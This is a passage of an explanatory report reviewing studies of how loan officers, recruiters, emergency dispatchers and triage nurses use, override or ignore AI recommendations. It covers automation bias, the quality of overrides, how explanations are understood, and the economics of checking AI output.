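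The other sign, asking for documents the AI has already processed, is even more ambiguous. A reviewer who asks to see a bank statement may be rejecting the AI's advice or doing the checking that oversight depends on. Officers also asked for documents less often when they had soft information such as a referral. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for all twelve factors together, the link between document requests and lower profit was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that rechecking the AI's inputs does harm.

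Rereading the same data is still unlikely to be the most useful thing officers do. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) found that a machine-learning model at another Chinese small-business lender substantially outperformed loan officers at processing recorded financial and personal data. *AI Innovation for Credit* (Morse, 2024) cites a randomised experiment in car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in which algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. Both studies compared people with a model, whereas the Zhejiang officers had the model's recommendation and could add to it.

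Together, the twelve factors, the month, the industry and the individual officer explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so the company could not use them to reliably predict which overrides would improve results.

### Assessing officers on defaults

Until mid-2024, the company had no formal policy for assessing loan officers, who received a salary and a bonus. From 1 July, it assessed them on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months, giving the two measures equal weight.

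Soft information then became more valuable. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points. The loss associated with coming from the same province as the officer fell from 1.57 to 0.31 points, and the loss for remote areas fell from 0.88 to 0.20. Officers who had to answer for defaults had more reason to ask whether a borrower's son would help with repayments, and less reason to do favours for people from their own province.

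Other problems got worse. The loss associated with being behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, perhaps because approval numbers still made up half of the assessment. Decisions in the busiest hours had been no worse than others, but were now associated with a loss of 0.60 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that decisions became more tiring when quality mattered more. They also found larger losses on borrowers with loans elsewhere, and interpret this as officers relying less on the AI once their pay depended more on the outcome.

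The new policy may not have caused all of this. It applied to every officer at once, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that brings in applications. A single executive had run both, so the split alone could have reduced the pressure to approve. The researchers also dropped loans that were not yet due, so the later sample probably contains more loans that borrowers repaid quickly. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the officers' average contribution rose after July, so it is unclear whether the policy made the company better off overall.

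### Defaults and missing applications

Liu also commented on the Zhejiang study in slides that share its title (*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu, 2026). Liu's main objection is that Chen and colleagues assumed a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's, although the AI usually recommended a smaller loan.

Suppose an officer raises the AI's limit from CNY 100,000 to CNY 200,000. The borrower draws all of it, can't keep up with the repayments, and the company loses CNY 20,000. The borrower would have kept up with the repayments on the smaller loan, and the company would have earned CNY 7,000, so the officer's decision cost it CNY 27,000. The study's method instead records a loss of CNY 10,000 for the AI's decision, half the officer's loss, so the officer's decision looks only CNY 10,000 worse.

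These amounts are invented and probably exaggerate the problem. About 16% of the loans went into default, but the company counts any payment more than ten days late as a default and nearly always recovers the money it lent. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they left out the defaulted loans, but this also removes the cases in which a generous officer could have done the most damage.

The estimate for the AI also assumes that borrowers would have accepted its higher interest rates. Some would probably have gone to a competitor and earned the company nothing, so the comparison makes the officers look worse than they were.

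Chen and colleagues also tried assuming borrowers would draw the same amount on the AI's terms, up to its limit, as in the second calculation above. Under that assumption, only two of the five soft-information factors remained statistically significant. Same-province ties, remote areas, pressure to approve and loans elsewhere all still mattered. The evidence about what makes officers' decisions worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that soft information improves them.

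The missing applications are harder to deal with, because Chinese privacy law does not allow the company to keep information about people it has refused. Nobody can check whether the officers turned away good businesses. The company says officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI has approved. Liu suggests publishing the refusal rate, which would be a minor concern below 5% but would call for stronger caveats on the findings about individual factors at 20–30%. The missing applications particularly affect soft information, because the data include a promising story only if the officer believed it enough to approve the loan.

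The study can't isolate the effect of the interview either, because every applicant had one. To measure it, the company could have officers decide a random sample of applications using only the AI's report.

### Profit is not fairness

A profitable decision can be unfair to the borrower. In the worked example, the officer charged two percentage points less than the AI recommended, which helped the borrower but counted against the officer in the profit calculation. Profit also includes money the company recovers after a default. Its collectors may put social pressure on a borrower by contacting relatives and business associates, and the calculation does not include the harm this causes.

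Soft information can favour people who already have advantages. A referral from an existing client or a son with money to spare may be good evidence that someone will repay, but an equally reliable applicant may have neither. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI, cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour better-off groups. But the Zhejiang officers approved more than 11,000 loans that the AI would have refused, and some of those borrowers may have had poor data through no fault of their own. Chen and colleagues do not compare outcomes for different social groups, and a proper test would also need the refused applications.

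### A slider for trade creditors

An earlier experiment did not have to estimate what the AI would have earned. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the customer pay later. The companies used the Credit2B platform, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Many companies restricted how far their staff could depart from that limit.

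In November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The instructions invited staff to use their "expertise and private information". The other companies still saw a fixed number. Moving the slider changed the credit report that many staff needed for internal approval, so they could disagree with the model and still have the right paperwork. Staff did not have to interview the customer or write down a reason to use the slider.

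Before the change, actual lending differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average in both groups. The difference then grew 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the other. Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue also fell 13% more in the slider group, so the extra discretion seems to have improved lending on average.

The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference to late payment among publicly traded customers or private ones with accounts. Costello and colleagues think this is because the model already had enough information about them. Late payment got worse among customers with several suppliers competing for their business, but the slider group's sales orders grew more overall. Its staff may have accepted more risk to win business. The abstract of the published version,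 *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports stronger effects in competitive markets without mentioning the rise in late payment, so the result for customers with competing suppliers seems less settled.

The slider may have worked by drawing staff's attention to the credit limit and the possibility of changing it, rather than by letting them use soft information. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra departures from the model were concentrated among newer customers, whom staff had had less time to learn about. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has little payment history for them. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent and can't settle the question with usage records.

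In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes a field experiment on loan decisions in which too much disagreement with the algorithm made the results worse. People improved on the algorithm when they overrode it mainly in cases where they noticed a contradiction in its output. Interviewing the applicant isn't enough to spot such a contradiction, because the officer must also read that output.

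## Hiring: what recruiters do with AI recommendations

Chen and colleagues judged the Zhejiang loan officers by profit, so their study could not show whether overrides were fair to borrowers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested fairness directly in an experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others from an AI that did not. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that the professionals followed the two AIs equally often.

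### Hiring people to add up numbers

The researchers wanted the professionals to choose among real people whose performance was known. They first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries as "applicants" and gave them two tasks. In the job task, applicants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and got 61 right on average. In the loan task, they learned that a lender's 100 points would grow to 300 and decided how many to pay back. They chose 108 on average.

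The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from each applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI left out both, which lowered its measured accuracy from about 92% to 85% for loans and from 91% to 85% for jobs. These figures may be too high, because the team did not keep back a separate set of applicants for a final test.

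Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI. The others saw a feature attribution in plus and minus signs, with a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for the applicant. They didn't have to click anything to see it. The researchers had told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. HR staff earned more if the person they hired was good at arithmetic, and bankers earned more if the borrower repaid more.

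### Equal use of the fair and the discriminatory AI

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but participants did not, and they did not rate it as fairer in the questionnaire afterwards. The warning therefore seems to have had little effect.

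The professionals would have earned more by always following either AI:

| | Without AI | With AI | If they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR, discriminatory AI (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| HR, fair AI (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Banking, discriminatory AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Banking, fair AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

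They did not lose much by ignoring it, though. HR staff earned 4 points per correct sum, and 100 points were worth €4.30. For those with the discriminatory AI, the lost earnings were

(64.8 − 59.9) × 4 × €0.043 = €0.84

With the fair AI, the loss was about €0.22, so someone who preferred to trust their own judgement, or who objected to the AI's use of gender, could act on that at very little cost.

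Even a weak influence can change who gets the job. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans on average. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, while the discriminatory AI pushed choices towards men and Germans. The report is inconsistent about the size of the gender effect. Its summary says the discriminatory AI created a bias against women, but its detailed results describe a smaller bias against men. The shift towards men was clearest among male professionals, who favoured women without AI and men with the discriminatory AI.

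Before the full report came out, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) said that participants in the study "largely ignored AI advice", and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concluded that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The full report describes a more selective pattern. People overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences and accepted its advice more readily when it agreed with them.

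Gender and nationality therefore still affected the decisions after they were removed from the software. German professionals were biased against Italian applicants both without AI and with the fair AI. A bias audit like those required by New York City's hiring law might miss this bias if it examined only the software's scores.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the concern that an unbiased AI could help a biased manager discriminate more precisely. Suppose a female applicant would perform at 7 and a male applicant at 6, and the manager will hire the woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. If an AI reports both numbers exactly, the manager hires the man. Without the AI, the manager has to guess, and might hire the woman after estimating her at 8 and the man at 5. The experiment did not support this concern, since the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about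 as much with either AI as without one.

People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than people who said they had not. This casts further doubt on using surveys to measure consultation, including self-reports such as those of the kidney transplant physicians.

The report does not describe what the professionals looked at, so it is unclear whether they ignored the grades or studied them and disagreed. Of the 1,340 people who began the hiring version, the researchers excluded 427 for failing questions about the instructions, so the professionals who remained were probably more careful than average.

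### Putting the employer first

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards, and seven of them joined group workshops. Because these were volunteers, their views may not be typical but do suggest reasons for the results that the choices alone could not show.

Several put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. A clearer screen would not help with such reviewers, because they could open the case, understand the explanation and recognise the bias, yet leave the result unchanged.

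Other participants dismissed the AI because, they said, it just adds up an applicant's characteristics, whereas people consider how those characteristics fit together. The models could take combinations into account, but the explanations were generated with LIME, which replaces a complicated model with a simple sum for the case at hand. The screen therefore listed each characteristic with its own plus or minus sign. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that this gave participants the wrong impression.

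The professionals also doubted that software could judge an interview, which many considered the most important part of hiring. They wanted scores from 0 to 100 instead of a few grades, reasons for the grades, and guidance on when to override the AI. Those from banking particularly wanted to know how earlier decisions had turned out. The experiment gave no such feedback, so they could not learn over the 12 choices whether the AI was better than they were.

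### Choosing between equally good candidates

In a US experiment, people followed a biased AI much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 online participants, who were not professional recruiters, to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from construction manager to housekeeper. Each participant completed four rounds, the first without AI, and had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates for an interview.

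Two of the five candidates were White, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other, so a person with no racial preference would pick two White candidates about half the time.

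The researchers simulated the AI's advice. In the moderate versions, they set the level of bias by testing how three real language models ranked the résumés, and also reversed its direction. In the severe versions, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates:

| AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
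|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants matched its bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the bias was severe, participants followed it slightly less closely, but in about nine rounds out of ten most of the candidates they chose still came from the group the AI favoured.

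The four candidates were about equally qualified, so participants may have used the AI to break a tie, which is sensible if the AI is unbiased. Someone who saw the moderate bias only once had little chance of spotting a pattern. The severe bias was easier to see because the AI recommended both members of one group and neither member of the other. The experiment does not show that people would follow a biased AI as closely if it recommended a clearly worse candidate.

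A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. Among those who called its recommendations poor, the preference for White candidates in high-status jobs was 44.6% lower when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when the AI's severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Hiring experience made no clear difference. These comparisons were exploratory.

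Wilson and colleagues also tried an intervention that resembles workplace bias training. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%. For Asian candidates, the main change was that people chose them less often for low-status jobs, by a similar amount.

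This is weak evidence that the test protects people from a biased AI. The overall link between the order of the tasks and the status of the job was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. There was also no significant link between the order of the tasks and the AI's advice. The test may have made people think about stereotypes in general, whether or not they had an AI to resist. In that case, if an AI already favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs, the test would push people further in the AI's direction.

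The two experiments' figures can't be compared directly, but the professionals in Europe clearly gave the AI less weight. They were choosing between people who differed in age, education or income, and had just listed which characteristics they preferred, so they had their own grounds for a decision. They also received a small payment based on their results. The American participants received a flat fee and had little besides the AI to separate the candidates. Automation bias may therefore be most serious in close decisions, where a reviewer has no strong opinion to weigh against the recommendation.

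### Explanations that HR managers liked but misread

A recruiter who does study the explanation may still misunderstand it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a screen from commercial software that ranks job applicants. On the original screen, the top candidate had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the candidates below, with no explanation.

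Every manager first judged this screen without an explanation. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned each manager to one of three versions that added

- a list of important features,
- a counterfactual explanation, labelled "What if?", or
- the general criteria behind the ranking.

The managers rated how trustworthy, clear and useful each screen was. All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The increase was statistically significant only for managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high.

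To test understanding, the researchers gave the managers five statements about the screen, such as "The data foundation is known." The managers could answer yes, no or "you can't tell". Someone guessing at random would get 1.7 right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation appeared, with significant changes in bold:

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
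|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | **1.98 → 3.35** |
| "What if?" | **2.93 → 2.36** | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | **2.73 → 2.17** | **2.68 → 2.20** | **2.48 → 2.04** |

Showing the ranking criteria made every group less accurate, even though managers with medium or high AI knowledge preferred that screen to the plain one, which had no explanation. They may have answered yes or no when the right answer was still "you can't tell". Fatigue could have contributed, since everyone saw the plain screen first, but it would not explain why scores rose in some groups.

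The one large improvement was probably smaller than it looks. The high-knowledge managers who saw the feature list started with a score of 1.98 on the plain screen, close to guessing, while the other two high-knowledge groups averaged about 2.4. Measured from 2.4, the gain would be about one correct answer instead of 1.4. That is still substantial, and it supports using short lists of features over the other two formats. But the managers rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highest did worst on the plain screen, so an employer could not safely use such ratings to decide who gets which explanation.

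Kalff and Simbeck also studied how vendors present their hiring tools in advertising material. Most of the dashboards advertised as AI did not label their results as AI-generated, and they showed scores for things like expected performance without explaining how the software had calculated them. Paying customers may see more than the advertisements show. If they don't, a recruiter who never consults the explanation may not have one. The recruiters at the consumer goods firm, who displayed AI graphs they could not interpret, had a similar problem until they helped redesign the report.

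### Better AI, less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua examined whether recruiters work less hard when the AI is more accurate. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés for mathematical ability and randomly assigned them AI help of different quality. The applicants had taken a real skills test, so he could check the recruiters' assessments against the results.

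Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. They also assessed candidates less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI, who stayed more alert and learned when to depart from its advice. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

The result shows that an employer cannot work out the quality of the final decisions by adding a recruiter's skill to the AI's, because the recruiter may put in less effort as the AI improves. This does not mean that employers should buy bad software. Recruiters might also be more careful when choosing a colleague they will have to work with than when reading 44 résumés in a study.

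### When a check pays for itself

It can be reasonable for recruiters to put in less effort when the AI is better, because checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong. Economists use the term *rational inattention* for the idea that people direct their limited attention to where they expect it to be most useful. On this view, a recruiter who doesn't open an explanation may have sensibly judged that checking was unlikely to reveal an error.

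The value of checking one case is

error rate × share of errors the reviewer detects × loss avoided

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who checks detects 60% of the errors, and each corrected error saves $500:

0.05 × 0.60 × $500 = $15

If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same check is worth

0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6

A check that costs $10 of staff time pays in the first situation but not in the second. The break-even error rate is 3.3%.

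Less checking doesn't have to make decisions worse. With the first AI, a reviewer who checks every case leaves 40% of the errors uncorrected, so 2% of the final decisions are wrong. With the second AI, 2% are wrong without any checks, and the employer saves $10 a case. Dell'Acqua's recruiters cut back too far, since their assessments became less accurate. That may still have suited the recruiters, who saved effort, but it would not suit an employer who was paying for good decisions.

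This argument depends on someone knowing the error rate. If nobody checks, an employer can't tell a 2% error rate from a 5% one, and wouldn't notice if the rate rose after a software change. Some checks are therefore worth paying for even when each one costs more than it saves. An employer could have staff review a random sample of recommendations and use the results to decide how much checking the rest need.

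An average error rate can also hide cases where a check would be worthwhile. Suppose the AI with the 2% error rate makes 80% of its mistakes on a fifth of the applicants, such as those with foreign qualifications. Its error rate for that group is 8%, so checking one of those applications is worth $24. Its error rate for the rest is 0.5%, so checking one is worth $1.50. A recruiter who checked only the first group would do better than one who checked everyone or no one.

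### When the applicant bears the loss

The calculation depends heavily on whose losses are included. The employer bears the loss if the AI recommends an unsuitable person, but if it wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant loses the chance of a job, while the employer can often hire someone almost as good.

Suppose a wrongful rejection costs the employer $50 and the applicant $5,000 in lost wages. At an error rate of 2%, the check is worth

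- 0.02 × 0.60 × $50 = $0.60 to the employer, and
- 0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $60 to the applicant.

An employer who counts only its own loss will not spend $10 on this check, although it is worth six times that much to the applicant. The applicant can't pay for it, and usually does not know that a mistake was possible. Skipping the review is rational for the employer and harmful overall. (The amounts are invented, and the applicant's loss is partly another candidate's gain if there is only one job. It is a clearer loss to society if the job goes to someone who does it worse, or if the same software rejects the applicant everywhere.)

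An employer mainly notices its own losses, like the German banks, which saw defaults but not wrongful refusals. If it responds only to the mistakes it sees, it will tend to check recommendations to hire and neglect recommendations to reject, where applicants most need a second look.

The employer also bears the $10 cost, not the recruiter. A recruiter whose manager tracks speed, as Cigna did with its doctors, can lose more than that by making a check and gain nothing personally.

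### The case against more overrides

Checking does harm if reviewers replace good recommendations with bad decisions. In the 5% example, suppose the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations, at a loss of $500 each:

0.95 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.50

This reduces the value of the check from $15 to $5.50, which is less than its $10 cost. Correct recommendations outnumber errors 19 to one, so overruling even a small share of the correct ones can cancel most of the benefit.

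Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer than those hired before.

Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner, even when the researchers compared similar pools of applicants. If these managers had been using valuable soft information, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Green applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

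The finding is strongest for jobs like these, where people often leave quickly and how long they stay is a reasonable measure of a good hire. It is weaker evidence about senior jobs, where an interview may reveal more than a test. It is also an average, so some exceptions may have been excellent. And a test can predict well overall while treating one group unfairly, and how long employees stay would not necessarily reveal this.

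Still, an employer should not treat a high override rate as a sign of good oversight. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment often departed from the AI and gained nothing by it on average. Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions but did not measure how carefully managers read the test results before making an exception. Their evidence is therefore a reason to limit or review overrides, but not to discourage managers from looking at the results.

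## Emergency triage: AI alerts for dispatchers and triage nurses

Emergency dispatchers and triage nurses have to decide within minutes, often while still talking to the caller or patient, whereas a recruiter can usually come back to a résumé later. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, showing dispatchers correct alerts about cardiac arrest did not significantly increase the number of arrests they recognised. In US emergency departments, nurses who see an AI's suggested urgency level have changed how they sort patients, but the published evaluations do not show whether the nurses read the reasons given for the suggestion.

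### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest before telling the caller to start CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) examined whether software could help. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, so it tested older technology.

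The software analyzed each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen without blocking other work. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. The tool gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

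Each time the software suspected an arrest, a random-number program decided whether to show the alert or suppress it. The same dispatchers therefore handled both kinds of call. Blomberg and colleagues compared 654 calls about arrests that a national registry later confirmed:

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
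| Average time until the software suspected an arrest | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant.

### Why accurate alerts changed so little

Dispatchers missed only 9.5% of these arrests when the alert was suppressed, so perfect use of the alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10 points. They found a difference of 2.6 points, and a rough calculation puts the plausible range at about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The alerts may therefore have had no effect or prevented more than half of the misses.

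Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But the trial could include only arrests that the software had detected, and these seem to have been easier for people to recognise too.

On average, the alert appeared 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. When the software suppressed it, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. They therefore took about as long with the alert as without it, perhaps because they kept asking their own questions until they were satisfied. If they had acted on every alert immediately, they would have recognised these arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

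They had some reason to hesitate, because about 82% of the alerts were false. The software wrongly suspected an arrest in only 2.6% of other calls, but there were about 150 of those for every real arrest:

- correct alerts: 1,110 × 0.85 ≈ 940
- false alerts: 167,939 × 0.026 ≈ 4,370

Following every alert in the trial would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests, but it would also have led to 1,519 extra emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That may be worthwhile, since it would have increased such responses by only 2.7%. In nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, the patient got the full cardiac-arrest response anyway. During a single call, however, a dispatcher knows only that the last few alerts were probably wrong. The number of alerts is unlikely to have tired dispatchers, since the whole centre received only about five a day.

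Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained dispatchers more, and that staff would need confidence in the software. They did not measure trust, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The trial itself may have made trust harder to build. Overloaded servers left a quarter of all calls unprocessed, and the software suppressed half of the alerts in the rest, so dispatchers could infer very little from the absence of an alert. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

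The clearest cases of non-use in the trial are 22 calls in which the alert was correct and on the screen, but the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how many of these dispatchers overlooked the alert and how many saw it but did not believe it. A louder alert might help those who overlooked it, and showing the reason for the alert might help those who did not believe it.

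### Later work on emergency calls

There have been few trials since. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. One tested software that ranked less urgent patients when ambulances were scarce. The two trials showed no consistent improvement, and Lee and colleagues judged one to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other. Most of the remaining studies tested models on old records.

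*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model, built in Norway, that combines the conversation with the patient's medical history. It identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, but it also wrongly flagged about 20% of other calls as possible strokes. At that rate, a centre like Bergen's would get more than 10,000 false alerts a year from its 56,000 calls. The researchers have not yet tuned the threshold or shown the predictions to operators during calls, so the problem seen with the Copenhagen software has not had a chance to arise.

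Another approach is to have the AI talk to the caller. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* compares AI-generated CPR instructions with those that dispatchers gave in 12 real calls. The comparison was a proof of concept and did not test whether dispatchers would use the AI's advice.

### An urgency level on the nurse's screen

When a patient arrives at a US emergency department, a triage nurse typically assigns a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) cites a study of 5.3 million visits in which nurses, working without AI, assigned the wrong level to one in three patients. They gave level 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment.

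Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO, which suggests triage levels to nurses. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022), the nurse first questions the patient and takes vital signs. Within seconds, the software shows a suggested level and an explanation, and the nurse assigns the final level.

The tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high, it suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the chance of admission determines whether it suggests 3, 4 or 5. It explains the suggestion by turning SHAP values into plain language. Levin helped invent the tool and works for Danaher, whose subsidiary Beckman Coulter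 bought the company behind it, so the favourable results below come partly from people with a stake in them.

### Agreeing with the AI and changing a rating

Nurses usually agree with the software's suggestion. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, they accepted the triage level suggested by an earlier version 85% of the time and recorded a reason when they overrode it, according to *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017). One reason to override the software is that it cannot see the patient. A nurse there described patients whom the computer rated "a rock-solid 4" but who looked sicker in person.

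The 85% agreement rate includes many cases that the AI did not decide, because nurses would have chosen the same level anyway. *HopScore*, a summary of the project that produced the tool, published by the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), reports that the AI's level matched the nurses' own rating on the standard scale 80% of the time. To find out how often nurses change their minds, a hospital would have to record the level they choose before and after they see the AI's suggestion.

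Changes in the overall pattern of ratings are better evidence that the tool influences nurses. Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at three emergency departments in one health system:

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The departments also saw about 7,800 more patients in the second period. If all of them had been minor cases, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen to only about 30%. The rest of the increase suggests that nurses rated similar patients as less urgent than before, although the mix of patients may have changed in other ways.

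### Waiting times and missed serious illness

A lower triage level can shorten a patient's visit, because many hospitals send minor cases to a fast track where they do not need a bed. The median visit at the three departments fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the drop to the tool.

The evidence so far suggests that moving more patients to levels 4 and 5 has not hidden serious illness, which is another risk. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the original evaluation by Taylor and colleagues, says that nurses with the tool identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. Patients with critical conditions also moved to critical care more than two hours sooner.

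Neither evaluation had a control group. The departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital and how many staff were available. Taylor and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it is unclear whether better sorting improved their health.

Nurses who agreed with the AI more often generally did better than the AI alone, and those who agreed least did worse than the AI alone. Taylor and colleagues note that the first group may have been better nurses, who could tell when the AI was right. If so, pressing the others to agree more often would hide their weaker judgement without improving it, though it might still prevent some bad overrides.

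Nurses may add little to some AI predictions. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, as summarised by epocrates, a model predicted hospital admission with 85.4% accuracy and nurses with 81.6%, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. However, predicting admission is different from judging urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day.

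### Do nurses read the explanation?

The published evaluations do not show whether nurses read the explanations. TriageGO displays its explanation next to the suggested triage level, so nurses don't need to click to see it, and there are no clicks to count. A nurse who agrees with the suggestion may have read the whole explanation or only the level. The reasons that Johns Hopkins nurses recorded for overrides could partly show whether they read the explanations, since a nurse who wrote that the AI had relied on an old diagnosis must have seen that diagnosis mentioned.

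*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses in Shanghai who had used an AI triage system for at least three months. Nurses who found the system's reasons understandable viewed it more favourably, as did nurses who felt they could question or override it without blame. The two links were about equally strong. But the survey asked about attitudes and intentions, which may differ from what nurses do. In Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring experiment, people's statements about relying on the AI did not match their choices.

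UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, introduced a similar tool called KATE AI. Experienced nurses worried about errors and liability, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. Managers assured them and their union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding the tool.

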